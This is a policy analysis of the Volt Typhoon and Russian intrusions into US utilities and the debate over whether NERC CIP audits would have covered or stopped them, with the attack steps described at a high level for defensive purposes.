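The figure could still be right for the attackers' total time in the network. DHS officials wanted to keep watching them to learn their methods, and Lawler said this left the utility exposed for about another month. Adding 30 days gives 292 to 319 days, so Dragos may have counted up to the eviction. Headlines that gave the stay as ten months also fit this longer period better.

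With CISA's help, the utility removed the attackers by rebuilding its network from scratch and isolating the important parts from each other. Dragos says its findings allowed responders to remove the attackers, while Lawler mainly credits the federal experts, because a utility of Littleton's size does not have the staff to build such a network. CISA then tested the new network with a simulated attack and a vulnerability scan, both of which it offers to utilities for free. A year later, Lawler knew of no harm to the utility or its customers.

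### Whether the attackers reached the controls

Published accounts differ on how far the attackers got. TechRadar's *Volt Typhoon threat group had access to American utility networks* reports that they were inside the control network for ten months. According to the MITRE summary, network segmentation, the division of a network into separate parts, kept them out of it.

| Source | Where the attackers were | Basis |
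|---|---|---|
| TechRadar | In the control network for ten months | News report on Dragos's findings |
| Dragos | "Close to" the control network | Its own monitoring at the utility |
| American Public Power Association | On a flat network, fully open to anyone with an administrator's login | The general manager's account |
| MITRE | Outside the control network | Summary of a trade-press article |

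The segmentation claim is the weakest of the four. Lawler listed the flat network among the utility's main vulnerabilities, and Dragos listed the mixing of business and control traffic among the problems the utility had before Dragos's product arrived. The utility may have had a partial barrier, but most of the separation was added during the rebuilding.

TechRadar's version goes beyond what Dragos reported. Dragos wrote only that the Chinese hackers were close to a control network, though it had a commercial reason to announce that it had caught them inside one. The difference matters less on a flat network, which has no firm border between control systems and the rest. A summary of CBS's 60 Minutes report, *’60 Minutes’ spotlights Chinese hacking of Massachusetts town’s utility network* (2025), even describes the hacked network as the one that controls the chemicals in the drinking water.

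AA24-038A describes a case that may be the same intrusion. Over nine months, attackers inside a water-sector organisation moved to a server next to its control equipment and looked through the saved connections in PuTTY, a program for logging in to other machines remotely. The connections led to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation, though AA24-038A states only that the attackers "potentially" had access to these systems. Littleton runs both water and electricity, and the duration is consistent with the intrusion there. AA24-038A also came out less than three months after federal agents arrived in Littleton. The match is circumstantial, because AA24-038A does not name the victim.

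The attackers at Littleton could probably have reached control equipment, since they had months on a network where an administrator's login gave access to everything. None of these reports describes them operating that equipment.

### VOLTZITE and Volt Typhoon in 2025 and 2026

Dragos has reported VOLTZITE activity beyond Littleton. The group targeted electricity transmission and distribution companies in Africa in August 2023, according to Fortune (2024). Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, said at the time that the group chose strategic targets rather than attacking whatever it could.

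In its annual report on 2025, Dragos said VOLTZITE had gone beyond taking data from business networks and was interacting directly with devices connected to control networks and stealing sensor and operational data, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. Dragos also described a second group, SYLVANITE, which breaks into utilities and passes the access to VOLTZITE. It linked both groups to attacks through flaws in Ivanti products and in Trimble Cityworks, a mapping and asset management program. Dragos warned that the maps utilities keep in such programs can help an attacker plan a precise disruption.

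Lee told reporters that the group was still getting into US infrastructure and that there were compromised sites "we will never find". He thought that several of the largest electricity companies could find and remove the attackers but that water utilities would probably never be able to. Lee's company sells intrusion detection, and nobody can check his claim about sites that are never found.

In *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026), Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting undersecretary of energy, similarly said that hackers had probably already entered infrastructure operators' business networks and were waiting. He was especially worried about grids that serve military bases, some of which belong to small rural utilities with one person working on IT.

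In May 2026 CISA issued guidance called CI Fortify, which tells utilities to plan for a conflict in which attackers already have some access to their control networks. According to POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* (2026), utilities should prepare to operate for weeks or months without outside connections. The attackers' access is a planning assumption, and CISA did not say how many control networks they have entered. In October, Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, went further, saying that Beijing-linked hackers were embedding themselves in infrastructure, including control systems. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* reported that he was speaking about a Chinese company that supports other hacking groups, so his statement was not specifically about Volt Typhoon.

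More technical evidence followed on 28 October 2026, when Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, published its findings on a relay network it calls Silent Train. Zetter (2026) pointed out in *Silent Train* that officials had long described Volt Typhoon as highly sophisticated but had given few details. The Littleton intrusion revealed little about the group's skill because the utility had missed a patch.

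In December 2023 the FBI disrupted the KV Botnet, a network of hacked routers that Volt Typhoon used to hide its connections. The group had already begun to build another relay network, Silent Train, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026). Each connection passes through a chain of hacked devices, which the attackers take apart after use. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, said the group could build a new chain in less than two minutes. Sessions lasted about four hours on average, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). Blocking the address used in one attack therefore gives little protection against the next.

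The group used these chains to attack management systems, from which administrators control many devices at once. Taking over such a system saves the attackers most of the steps they would otherwise need inside a network. Black Lotus Labs counted at least four confirmed zero-days and one probable one in these attacks. Cisco researchers also found custom malware, KeyDrift, on some Cisco network controllers. They attributed it to a group whose infrastructure overlaps considerably with Silent Train, but did not identify that group as Volt Typhoon. If the two groups are the same, Volt Typhoon now uses its own software alongside the victim's tools in some attacks.

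Kapko (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* that the group was in hundreds of critical infrastructure networks, but the hundreds of victims that Black Lotus Labs notified also include universities, IT firms and defence contractors. Most targets were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, and they were concentrated in Hawaii, California and Texas. Lumen believes this pattern shows that the group was preparing to disrupt networks connected to the Indo-Pacific. The pattern supports that reading less strongly than the intrusions at water and power companies do, because an ordinary spy would also target defence contractors and government offices.

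In *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, DiMolfetta (2026) cites two anonymous sources who said that several unnamed utilities had dealt with problems related to Volt Typhoon over roughly the past year, and that the group had targeted Energy Department facilities. Dragos did not name any utilities in its findings on 2025 either. Horka warned against treating his team's observations as a full count of the group's activity, because the relay chains disappear so quickly.

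## Three views of what the intrusions show

Most of the public argument about what these intrusions mean for the CIP standards dates from 2018 to 2020, before anyone had publicly named Volt Typhoon. Critics of the standards concluded that audited compliance does not keep state attackers out. Defenders replied that the rules had worked where they applied. One could also argue that too little is public about these cases to judge the audits either way. Some people hold parts of more than one view. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, made points that support all three in a single piece of Senate testimony.

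### "Compliant but not necessarily secure"

On 14 February 2019, Senator Angus King of Maine asked James Robb, NERC's chief executive, "The Russians are already in the grid, are they not, Mr. Robb?" King was referring to the operator's screen that DHS had made public. Robb said he was not in a position to talk about it. King then asked whether anybody "red teams" the utilities, meaning that skilled testers attack them as an enemy would. Robb knew of nobody who did. King told him that a company can't really know it is safe "until somebody smart comes in and tries to attack you". The exchange is in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' transcript, *The Status and Outlook for Cybersecurity Efforts in the Energy Industry* (2020).

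Karen Evans, an assistant secretary of energy, told the same hearing that DHS ran such tests for organisations that asked, and Senator Maria Cantwell said the National Guard ran them in Washington State. At a U.S. Senate hearing a year earlier, the cybersecurity academic Barbara Endicott-Popovsky had said the Guard's work there showed a utility that it was vulnerable in places it had thought were secure. But the tests were voluntary, and King wanted to know whether anyone was trying to break into utilities that had passed their audits. He did not want to abolish the rules, and at the hearing where Evans spoke he demanded mandatory standards for gas pipelines too.

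David Whitehead, the chief operating officer of Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, which makes control equipment for power systems, told the committee that "you can be compliant but not necessarily secure". He argued that regulators usually react to past events, and that attackers start looking for another way in as soon as a new rule appears. In 2026, Anirban Ghosh, who leads work on the CIP standards at the engineering firm Black & Veatch, wrote that a facility can be "100% compliant with yesterday's rules yet still have security gaps" because new rules take years to write and enforce. He also warned that some operators mistake a low impact rating for low cyber risk.

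Lee (2018) made the most detailed case against relying on the standards in *The Industrial Cyber Threat Landscape*, his written testimony of 1 March, months before the DHS briefings on Russia. He argued that no regulation is adequate against determined attackers, because they are people and "we cannot regulate them away". His main example was patching, which the CIP standards require. Dragos had reviewed the flaws published in 2017 in industrial control products and found that 64% of the patches removed no risk, because the component was insecure to begin with. Lee had also helped investigate the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, in which hackers cut off electricity. Better patching of the control networks would not have stopped that attack, because the hackers exploited no software flaws inside them. They learned how the systems worked and then used ordinary functions to take control from the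 operators.

Lee's other complaint was that compliance takes up people and money that a company needs for security. He thought most utilities were in the middle, trying to keep up with the rules, and a rare few were worse off because they had diverted resources from existing security work. He asked for three to four years without new CIP rules. Failing that, he wanted rules that would require a company to have, for example, a threat intelligence programme but leave the details to the company. Lee had a commercial interest in this. He told the senators that some utilities wanted to install Dragos's technology but were afraid the next rule would make the investment worthless.

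Better evidence on the burden comes from *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with 22 people with experience of auditing, implementing, advising on or drafting the CIP standards. All 22 said preparing for an audit takes a great deal of time. One recalled a company that spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence, roughly a year's work for one person. Nine described mock audits, in which staff rehearse their answers, and ten thought audit preparation took more effort than its security value justified. Several also criticised the rules themselves. One said the detailed password requirements rule out passphrases, which are longer and simpler and which security specialists now tend to prefer.

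These interviews show that the burden is real, but not that it let any attacker in. Sahin and colleagues did not study the intrusions, and most of their interviewees had worked on implementation, so they had carried the burden themselves. Hours spent on evidence take time from security work only if the company would otherwise have spent them on it. All 22 interviewees also valued the standards as a baseline, and 17 considered fines essential.

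Other critics wanted stricter rules. Joe Weiss, a control-systems engineer, titled a 2020 Control Global blog post *The NERC CIPS are not designed to keep the electric industry safe*. He wanted requirements for the engineering devices closest to the physical equipment, on local distribution as well as the bulk grid, and he wanted regulators to treat connecting critical devices to the internet as a formal violation. In Control Global's *Russia has compromised the US grid this year*, he had already pointed to a NERC report on a utility device whose compromise went unnoticed for seven months. A campaigner wrote in Secure the Grid's *Senate Cybersecurity Hearing* that the 2019 testimony confirmed "the regulatory failure in our electric grid".

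The critics therefore agree on the problem but not on how to fix it. Lee wanted to pause new rules, while Weiss wanted more. The CIP consultant Tom Alrich (2019) wanted to reform both the standards and the way regulators enforce them. He also wanted federal money to defend local distribution, because the bases and dams that foreign hackers were probing matter to the whole country.

### "This investment is working"

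The defenders' best-known statement came from DHS spokesperson Lesley Fulop. When she played down the first briefing in July 2018, she also told POWER that the industry had spent heavily on defending itself against state attackers and that "this investment is working". She did not mention the CIP standards, and utilities also spend money on security that no rule requires. Her statement therefore supports the claim that the defences held, but supports the audits only indirectly.

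When Senator John Hoeven of North Dakota asked Robb how he knew that the grid was safe, Robb answered, "Because we have mandatory standards in place," and also cited the audits and fines. He had opened his testimony by saying that no cyberattack had ever caused a loss of load (a cut in customers' power) in the United States. In July 2019, Utility Dive reported that NERC made the same claim for all of North America, while warning that the threat was at an all-time high.

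Robb also said the standards are meant to give the most protection to the systems whose loss would do the most harm, and to contain any damage so that an incident in New Jersey stays in New Jersey. If that is the aim, an intruder in an office network or at a small generator has not defeated the standards, because their strictest requirements protect other systems. This is the defenders' strongest argument, and it explains why they can look at the same intrusions as King without being alarmed about the rules.

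Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, the trade group for investor-owned utilities, told CIO Dive in July 2018 that there was "no emergency today" and that grid operators had been working with the government on this particular threat for most of a year. He added that control systems differ so much from one another that they have some inherent security. In the same article, Joe Slowik, an analyst at Dragos, said engineers designed the grid to survive lightning and natural disasters, so failures do not spread easily. Both features make a national blackout less likely, but they would exist without audits, so they don't support the claim that audited rules kept the power on.

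The defenders also reject the idea that compliance distracts from security. Robb said he heard this often and was not sure he believed it, since the standards mostly require what a good utility would do anyway. NERC's advice to any company that had to choose was to put security first and deal with compliance afterwards. Robb also said that companies report most of the violations NERC handles themselves, including many of the 127 behind a record fine that month, which he saw as a sign that they take the rules seriously.

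At the 2018 hearing, the committee's chairman, Lisa Murkowski, asked Jim Matheson, the head of the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association, whether fear of fines made utilities concentrate on the wrong things. Matheson disagreed, saying the rules had "actually created the focus on what we ought to be looking at". He emphasised that the industry develops the standards itself through NERC. That may make the rules more practical, but it also gives companies a chance to weaken them. One person whom Sahin and colleagues interviewed had seen representatives of small utilities join drafting teams just to keep low-impact systems out of a standard.

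Steve Applegate came closest to a before-and-after comparison in *Reader feedback*, a 2015 reply to Weiss. He had visited 56 companies and wrote that all of them were far more secure once the CIP standards had forced them to spend money and take the threat seriously, though he granted that "everyone games the system". This is one man's impression, without measurements, and it predates most of the second Russian campaign. It is still useful because he described what changed at the companies after the standards took effect, which neither Fulop nor Robb did.

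After the attack in Ukraine, a writer on the website of SANS, a security training organisation, offered a more careful version of the same defence. The writer agreed that regulation is not the same as security, but found it hard to argue that the newer CIP standards make no difference "where applicable". The writer also noted that most US facilities like the ones attacked in Ukraine would have been outside the standards.

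### Why the cases may not test the audits at all

Nobody in these debates sets out the third view in full, so the argument below combines points that several people made separately, some for other purposes.

Testing whether audits keep state attackers out would require knowing which covered utilities the attackers tried to enter, which they entered, and what auditors had found at each one beforehand. If attackers got into utilities with clean audits as often as those with long lists of violations, the audits would be measuring something that did not matter to these attackers. A much lower rate among the clean ones would give defenders of the standards a good case. Nobody has published such a comparison, and outsiders can't make one because most of the victims are unnamed and the audit records are not public.

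Senator Ed Markey tried to get some of the missing information. After the Wall Street Journal reported on the Russian campaign, he sent questions to fourteen utilities and four agencies, including FERC and NERC, in August 2018 (Alrich, 2018). When King asked about the same campaign in public six months later, the head of NERC would not discuss it.

Official incident counts are a poor substitute. In comments to FERC, the grid-security campaigner Michael Mabee (2020) pointed out that the Department of Energy received 29 reports of cyberattacks on the grid between January 2010 and May 2019, while NERC's annual reports for the same period showed no cybersecurity incidents. Mabee was criticising the regulators, but his figures also show how much the total depends on who is counting and what they count. Everyone Sahin and colleagues interviewed thought it was unclear which incidents utilities must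 report. One said a utility sees hundreds or thousands of attempts a day and could report a lot of noise or nothing. Eight said utilities hesitate to report promptly because they do not trust the agencies that receive the reports.

In his 2018 testimony, Lee called the threat to industrial systems "largely unknown", because intelligence agencies and security companies mostly watch business networks and have few means of seeing into control networks. Each year, he said, the DHS team for industrial systems listed the most common way into those networks as "unknown". Evidence that the attackers mostly stayed in business networks is therefore less reassuring, since investigators were best able to look there.

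The attackers' aims are uncertain too. Slowik described the Russian activity as reconnaissance and preparation for possible later action. If the attackers had already collected what they wanted, they may have stopped without being blocked by any defence. The same problem arises with Volt Typhoon, which US agencies believe was keeping its access for a future conflict.

Hoeven came closest to making this argument in public. He kept asking Robb "How do you know?" and reminded him that financial regulators had been just as confident that firms had their risks under control shortly before the markets collapsed. Robb conceded that any complex system can fail, then returned to the standards, the audits and the fines, although Hoeven was asking whether those audits show that a utility is secure.

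The lack of records is a serious problem for any general claim about audits, whether King's or Robb's. It matters less for narrower claims, because one well-documented intrusion can show whether a rule applied to a particular machine and whether following it would have closed the route the attackers took.

### The questions that divide them

The slogan that compliance is not security does not divide the two sides. Robb told the Senate that standards alone are "clearly insufficient", and FERC's chairman, Neil Chatterjee, called them a floor, even though he considered them an effective framework. Lee, for his part, said that the work of complying with the CIP standards had made the bulk grid "the most resilient and well defended in the world". The real disagreement comes down to three questions of fact:

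1. **Did the audited rules cover the systems that the attackers entered?** If they did, the breaches count against the standards. If they didn't, the breaches show that the standards reach too few systems, but reveal little about how well they work on the systems they do reach.
2. **Would the required measures have stopped these attackers?** Robb believes that the rules describe good practice and that good practice protects. Lee believes that a skilled person with time and a working login will get around any fixed list of measures.
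3. **What does the absence of blackouts prove?** The defenders treat it as evidence that the rules work. It could also be due to the variety of equipment on the grid, or to attackers who were not yet trying to cause a blackout.

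## Were the breached systems covered by the audited rules?

Most of the breached systems that can be identified were outside the CIP standards. The suppliers' computers, Wolf Creek's office network and Littleton's network had no CIP requirements, and the small generator had few or none. The possible exceptions are control systems at utilities that investigators have never named, and some of the documents the attackers copied from office servers.

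### Who has to comply, and from when

The standards bind only companies in NERC's compliance registry. According to NERC's *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2008), which contains the registration criteria NERC proposed that year, NERC does not monitor companies outside the registry or hold them responsible for compliance. If it adds a company later, it can't fine that company for anything it did or failed to do before it was registered. NERC wanted to register every company with a material effect on the bulk grid. It thought registering the rest would cost far more than the gain in reliability justified.

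The computers that attackers entered can be outside the rules even if the utility is registered. The registry lists each company by function, such as generator owner or distribution provider, and the function determines which standards apply, according to NPCC (2024), the regional entity for the northeastern states. The CIP standards cover only the company's Bulk Electric System equipment and a few related systems.

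Whether the rules covered a breached system also depends on when the breach happened. During the Havex attacks, the impact ratings did not yet exist, and anything a company left off its own list of critical assets had no CIP protection. Folkerth dates the low-impact rules to 2017, but companies had until January 2020 to control physical and electronic access to low-impact sites. In the spring of 2017, when the attackers were sending fake résumés to engineers, the rules required little more of a low-impact site than a security awareness programme and a plan for responding to incidents.

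### The victims, classified

| Breached system | Rules that applied then | Impact rating | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' networks and websites, 2012–2017 | No CIP requirements | None | High |
| SCADA device at a US power plant infected with Havex | CIP version 3, if the owner had listed it as critical | Ratings did not yet exist | Low, because the plant is unnamed |
| Wolf Creek's business network, 2017 | Outside CIP; the NRC's rule covered the plant's safety, security and emergency systems | None | Fairly high |
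| Utilities' business networks, 2016–2017 | Outside CIP, except for protected information and servers that support covered systems | None for ordinary office computers | High for office computers, low for the exceptions |
| Very small generator, made public in 2018 | Probably outside CIP | Low at most | Fairly high |
| Jump boxes and control systems at unnamed utilities, both campaigns | Depends on the utility | Unknown | Low |
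| Littleton's network, 2023 | Outside CIP | None | High, although its registry status is unconfirmed |

The suppliers were clearly not covered. FERC's authority extends to users, owners and operators of the bulk power system, and a 15-person excavating company is none of these. Since 2020 utilities have had duties concerning the security of what they buy, but NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022) explains that these duties apply only to high- and medium-impact systems and fall on the utility rather than the supplier.

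Two regulators divided responsibility for cybersecurity at Wolf Creek. The CIP standards exempt systems that a nuclear plant protects under its NRC cybersecurity plan. The NRC's rule leaves out ordinary office computers unless compromising them would harm safety, security or emergency response. The plant belonged mainly to Westar Energy and Kansas City Power & Light, which would have had to register with NERC because they also had large power plants and high-voltage lines. But their registration would not have brought the nuclear company's email and file servers under the CIP standards.

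It is less certain whether the rules covered the small generator, because DHS never named it. If it consisted of one or two wind turbines, as the head of Southern Company believed, it produced a few megawatts. NERC is now registering wind, solar and battery plants that it used to consider too small, but one or two turbines would still be below the new minimum, which according to Folkerth is 20 MVA, or roughly 20 megawatts. The turbines could also have been part of a larger wind farm in the Bulk Electric System, in which case their controls would have been low impact. NERC uses the controls of a single 20 MW generator as an example of a low-impact system, even at a large plant.

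Littleton has no equipment in the Bulk Electric System, and Dragos does not mention a NERC registration or an impact rating in its case study. A small distribution utility can still be registered because it has a scheme that automatically cuts off customers, but the CIP standards cover such a scheme only when a common control system can cut off 300 MW or more, far more than two small towns use. Littleton's network would therefore have been outside the standards whether or not the utility was registered.

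Federal policy towards utilities of this kind relies on grants and advice. In a statement for the American Public Power Association, Lotto (2026) asked Congress to renew a federal programme that gives rural and municipal utilities money and technical help for cybersecurity.

The row for unnamed utilities matters most to the argument. At a utility with high- or medium-impact control systems, auditors examine the jump box used for remote access as an Intermediate System, so a break-in there would have breached an audited system. At a utility with only low-impact systems, no rule required one. If Alrich is right that the attackers entered several control centres, at least some of those were probably covered, and the defenders' claim that the rules worked where they applied would be hard to defend. Nobody has published the utility names or impact ratings needed to confirm this.

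### The rule that protects files on office servers

CIP-011 can apply to a document on an ordinary office server. The standard became enforceable with version 5 in 2016. It requires a company to identify sensitive information about its high- and medium-impact systems and to protect that information in storage, in transit and in use. NERC defines this information as anything about a covered system that someone could use to gain unauthorised access to it or threaten its security. NERC's examples include network layouts and collections of network addresses. The definition excludes details that pose no threat by themselves, such as a device's name.

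The files that the Russian attackers copied included network designs, vendor lists and layout diagrams. A network design for a medium-impact control centre would clearly have been protected information. A vendor list probably would not have been, and a layout diagram might have been, depending on how much it revealed about access to the equipment.

But CIP-011 would not have covered the same design if it described a low-impact plant. Many of the stolen files may have described such plants, since the first public alert mentioned data from generating facilities. A power plant's controls rate medium impact because of the plant's size only if a shared system could disrupt at least 1,500 MW of generation within 15 minutes. Most US plants are smaller than that, and NERC found that the great majority of plants with low-impact systems were below 500 MW. The diagrams were therefore probably outside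 the rule, unless the attackers chose unusually large plants or also copied files about control centres.

At Littleton the stolen material was more sensitive. *Securing Grid Communications Infrastructure* (2025), from Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research centre that studies the security of control systems, lists maps of the utility's grid, SCADA documents and login details for electrical substations. A working substation login is a very clear example of the kind of information CIP-011 is meant to protect, but the standard did not apply because Littleton had no high- or medium-impact systems.

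Even where CIP-011 did apply, a theft would not prove a violation. The standard requires a company to have a method of protecting the information and to follow it. Even if the company does so, an attacker who logs in as an authorised engineer can open the same files as the engineer.

### Whether small sites matter

The impact ratings are based on the same reasoning as DHS's reassurance about the small generator in 2018. NERC's review team argued that the grid is built to survive the loss of any single asset, so a hacker who takes out a line or a generator does no more harm to the grid than a lightning strike that trips the line or a failed bearing that stops the generator.

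In August 2019, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the analysis behind the 1,500 MW threshold had not considered a coordinated cyberattack on targets in different places. Attackers could choose several sites that each fall below the threshold and are therefore exempt from the full set of standards. FERC agreed with the GAO's recommendation to assess this risk and decide whether to change the threshold.

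NERC's staff reached a similar conclusion from data they had collected from utilities on low-impact sites. A break-in at one site would generally have only local effects, but an attacker who controlled many at once might cause an event across a whole interconnection, a very large grid whose generators all run in step, such as the one serving the eastern half of the country. NERC's board ordered a wider review in February 2021, after hackers compromised SolarWinds Orion, a network management program that many utilities and their suppliers used. At the same meeting, the board withdrew a proposal that might have allowed more control centres to count as low impact.

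The 1,500 MW threshold for medium impact applies to the combined generation that a shared control system could disrupt. NERC chose this figure because it is about the average reserve that a balancing authority, which matches supply and demand in an area, must keep available for a sudden loss. In NERC's example, a plant has two 800 MW units. If one control network can disrupt both, the possible loss is 1,600 MW and the shared system is medium impact. If the company gives each unit a separate network, each network can cause a loss of at most 800 MW, and both are low impact.

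Now suppose four gas plants of 450 MW each belong to four companies and have separate control networks. All four have low-impact systems. If they use the same remote-access product and an attacker finds a flaw in it, the possible loss is:

4 × 450 MW = 1,800 MW

This is 300 MW above the threshold, and the attacker has not touched a single system rated above low. The number of sites needed depends on their size:

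| Size of each site | Sites needed to reach 1,500 MW | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| 499 MW | 4 (three give 1,497 MW) | 1,996 MW |
| 300 MW | 5 | 1,500 MW |
| 100 MW | 15 | 1,500 MW |
| 20 MW | 75 | 1,500 MW |

The rules add sites together when one control centre operates them. A control centre running all four gas plants would rate medium, since the plants exceed 1,500 MW combined. But the rules rate sites separately if they share only a supplier or a software flaw. NERC's definition of a coordinated attack doesn't depend on who owns the sites, so the ratings leave out the kind of connection that raised concern in the review.

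Losing 1,800 MW would exceed an average reserve but would not necessarily cause a blackout. If the four plants were in four different areas, each operator would have to replace only 450 MW, and neighbouring areas could help. The attacker would also have to disrupt all the plants within minutes of each other. NERC's review raises the possibility of an interconnection-wide event but does not estimate how likely it is or how many sites an attacker would need to disrupt.

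Attackers can break into many small sites at once. INL reports that in 2023 attackers used a known flaw in one brand of firewall to break into at least 11 Danish companies in a first wave. The attackers in Poland in 2025 also hit many sites on one day. Using such access to cause a large loss of power is harder, but the loss could then grow by itself. Ghosh explains that losing several power sources at once can push the grid's frequency and voltage outside safe limits, and that protective equipment may then disconnect more plants and lines.

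The argument that small assets do not matter is therefore sound for a single attack on one site, but weak when a group can enter many utilities by the same method. It also covers only harm to the bulk grid, not harm to a single target such as a military base.

### What regulators have added for low-impact systems

The review team did not change the thresholds, and instead recommended stronger rules for the low-impact category. Version 5 had already increased the number of covered devices from a fairly small group of critical ones to millions, and the team feared that treating all of them strictly would take attention away from the most important ones. This technical argument is reasonable, but the decision should be treated with some caution because the team included not only staff from NERC and FERC but also representatives of the utilities' trade associations, whose members would have borne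 the cost of a lower threshold.

The team found serious gaps. In October 2022, a company had to limit network connections into a low-impact site to those it needed, but it didn't have to check the identity of users who came in over a permitted connection, require a second authentication factor, or look for malicious traffic. Two revisions of CIP-003, the standard for low-impact systems, partly address these gaps.

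| Measure at low-impact sites | Rules in October 2022 | CIP-003-9 | CIP-003-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit network connections to those needed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| See and cut off vendors' remote sessions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Detect malicious communications | No | Only in vendors' remote access | Yes, where the site can be reached over an outside network |
| Authenticate all remote users | No | No | Yes, where the site can be reached over an outside network |

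CIP-003-9 took effect on 1 April 2026, more than six years after NERC's staff recommended its main measures to the board in February 2020. FERC approved CIP-003-11 in Order No. 918 in 2026, but that standard is not yet in force. It follows the review team's recommendations, including one to protect users' login details as they travel over the network. The team identified the lack of multi-factor login as a gap, but it recommended authentication without specifying a second factor.

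Neither revision would extend the CIP standards to Littleton, Wolf Creek's office network or the suppliers. The small generator would benefit only if it turned out to be part of the Bulk Electric System.

### Whether narrow scope counts against auditing

A defender of audits can accept all of this and reply that the rules cover too little. No auditor was ever asked to examine Littleton's firewall or the Oregon excavating company's email. If a tax inspector checks only large firms, fraud at a small firm is not evidence of how good the inspections are. On this view, the known intrusions are a reason to widen the rules and provide little evidence about how well audits work.

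This reply is right about what auditors can find. The identified breaches don't show that an auditor missed anything, so critics are wrong to cite them as failed audits. The Littleton breach could even support the defenders' case, because the utility's weaknesses went uncorrected when no regulator was responsible for checking.

This argument is less convincing as a defence of the whole system. Audits need a written boundary, because auditors have to know which machines to ask about and companies have to know what they can be fined for. Attackers can then look for a way in from outside that boundary, as the Russians did when they started with suppliers. The boundary also affects how companies design their systems. NERC reports that many divided their plant networks after learning that shared controls would be rated medium impact. This reduced the damage that one intrusion could cause, but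 it also left the companies with fewer rules to follow. For a company that wants to avoid requirements, arguing for a narrower boundary while the standard is being drafted can be cheaper than complying.

Even the best-protected systems depend on equipment that the audited rules don't cover. INL points out that the CIP standards exempt the routers, modems and circuits that connect control centres to substations and power plants. The exemption dates from the early 2000s, when utilities leased these lines from telephone companies and regulators hesitated to impose rules on firms outside FERC's authority. A control centre can therefore pass its audit with no violations even if its commands travel unencrypted over another company's network.

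Scope also matters because officials have used the audits to reassure the public about the grid in general. Robb's assurance to Senator Hoeven, for instance, was not limited to high- and medium-impact systems. Evidence from systems that the audited rules didn't cover is a fair objection to such a broad statement, though it is not evidence against the audits themselves.

### The record that would settle the question

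Whether the rules covered a breached system depends on whether its owner was in the registry on the day of the breach and on the system's impact rating. The registry is public, but the victims' names and the ratings are not. DHS, the FBI and security companies know many of the names, and utilities and their regulators hold the ratings.

Even the names of companies that broke the rules are mostly secret. Mabee (2025) says in *Fifth Declaration of Michael Mabee*, a statement in his lawsuit against FERC for the names, that NERC stopped including them in its penalty notices in July 2010. FERC had given him 141 of the names and refused 1,349. FERC argues that the names are protected information about critical infrastructure and that releasing them could endanger people. Mabee replies that the companies corrected these violations years ago, and that NERC's public registry of 1,744 companies and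 their functions would help a terrorist more.

Mabee's argument is strong for old violations but weaker for current impact ratings, because a public list of low-impact sites would show attackers which sites have the weakest security requirements. Regulators could still show whether the standards covered the breached systems without naming any company. DHS and the FBI could give FERC their lists of victims in confidence, and FERC could publish how many of the breached systems were high impact, medium impact, low impact or outside the standards, and how many in each covered group had passed their latest audit.

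## Would compliance have stopped the methods used?

If the CIP standards had applied to every network the attackers entered, compliance would probably have blocked the Russians' main route into utilities in 2017. It would have done much less to stop Volt Typhoon once the group had a working administrator's login.

Suppose that every breached system, including office networks, was classified as medium impact and reachable from outside, and that its owner followed the rules in force at the time of the breach. Nobody has proposed regulating a payroll server like a large power plant, but this assumption lets us test whether the measures work without considering who has to comply.

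### The attack steps and the matching rules

Version 5 of the standards became enforceable in July 2016, ten months before the emails to Wolf Creek, so it is the version to compare with most of the second Russian campaign. Its patching and account rules were still in force when attackers entered Littleton's network in February 2023.

| Attack step | Matching requirement at the time | Likely result |
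|---|---|---|
| Doctored driver from an equipment maker's website, 2013–2014 | Version 3 had no rule on checking where software came from | Gets through |
| Email from a supplier's real account, 2017 | CIP-004-6 R1 (security awareness), CIP-007-6 R3 (malicious code) | Mostly gets through |
| Password hash leaking in outbound file-sharing traffic, 2017 | CIP-005-5 R1.3 (block traffic by default) | Blocked |
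| Remote login with only a stolen password, 2017 | CIP-005-5 R2.3 (multi-factor login) | Blocked, with some doubt about webmail |
| Copying of saved remote-access profiles, 2017 | CIP-011-2 R1 (information protection), CIP-005-5 R2 (remote access) | Files copied, but of little use without a second factor |
| Unpatched firewall, Littleton, 2023 | CIP-007-6 R2 (patching) | Probably blocked, perhaps narrowly |
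| Default passwords on control equipment, Volt Typhoon | CIP-007-6 R5.4 (change known default passwords) | Blocked where the device allows a change |
| Movement between machines with valid accounts, both groups | CIP-007-6 R4 and R5 (logging and authentication) | Logged, but not stopped |

Rules do little against an email from a supplier the recipient knows. US-CERT found that the PDF sent to staging targets contained no malicious code, only a link to a page that asked for a username and password, so a malware scanner had nothing to detect. Awareness training helps some people, such as the office manager who telephoned the supposed sender, but the attackers needed only one employee to be less careful. NCCIC sensibly advised companies to check traffic from trusted partners too, but CIP doesn't require this.

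The next step was easier to stop. CIP-005-5 requires a utility to have a reason for every kind of traffic it lets in or out through the perimeter, and to block everything else. Few offices could give a reason for sharing files with an unknown server abroad. US-CERT had published advice on blocking this traffic in January 2017, less than four months before the Wolf Creek emails. Many companies' firewalls blocked it, even on office networks where no CIP rule required them to.

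The saved connection profiles are a mixed case. CIP-011 would not have stopped an attacker who was using an engineer's account from copying them. A profile holds the address of a machine and sometimes a password. If the machine also asks for a code from a token, the attacker learns its address but can't log in with the profile alone.

### Remote login and patching

The multi-factor rule in CIP-005-5 reads, "Require multi-factor authentication for all Interactive Remote Access sessions." It applies to high-impact systems and to medium-impact systems that people can reach over a network from outside the perimeter. Earlier versions required strong controls to confirm a remote user's identity but did not specify a second factor.

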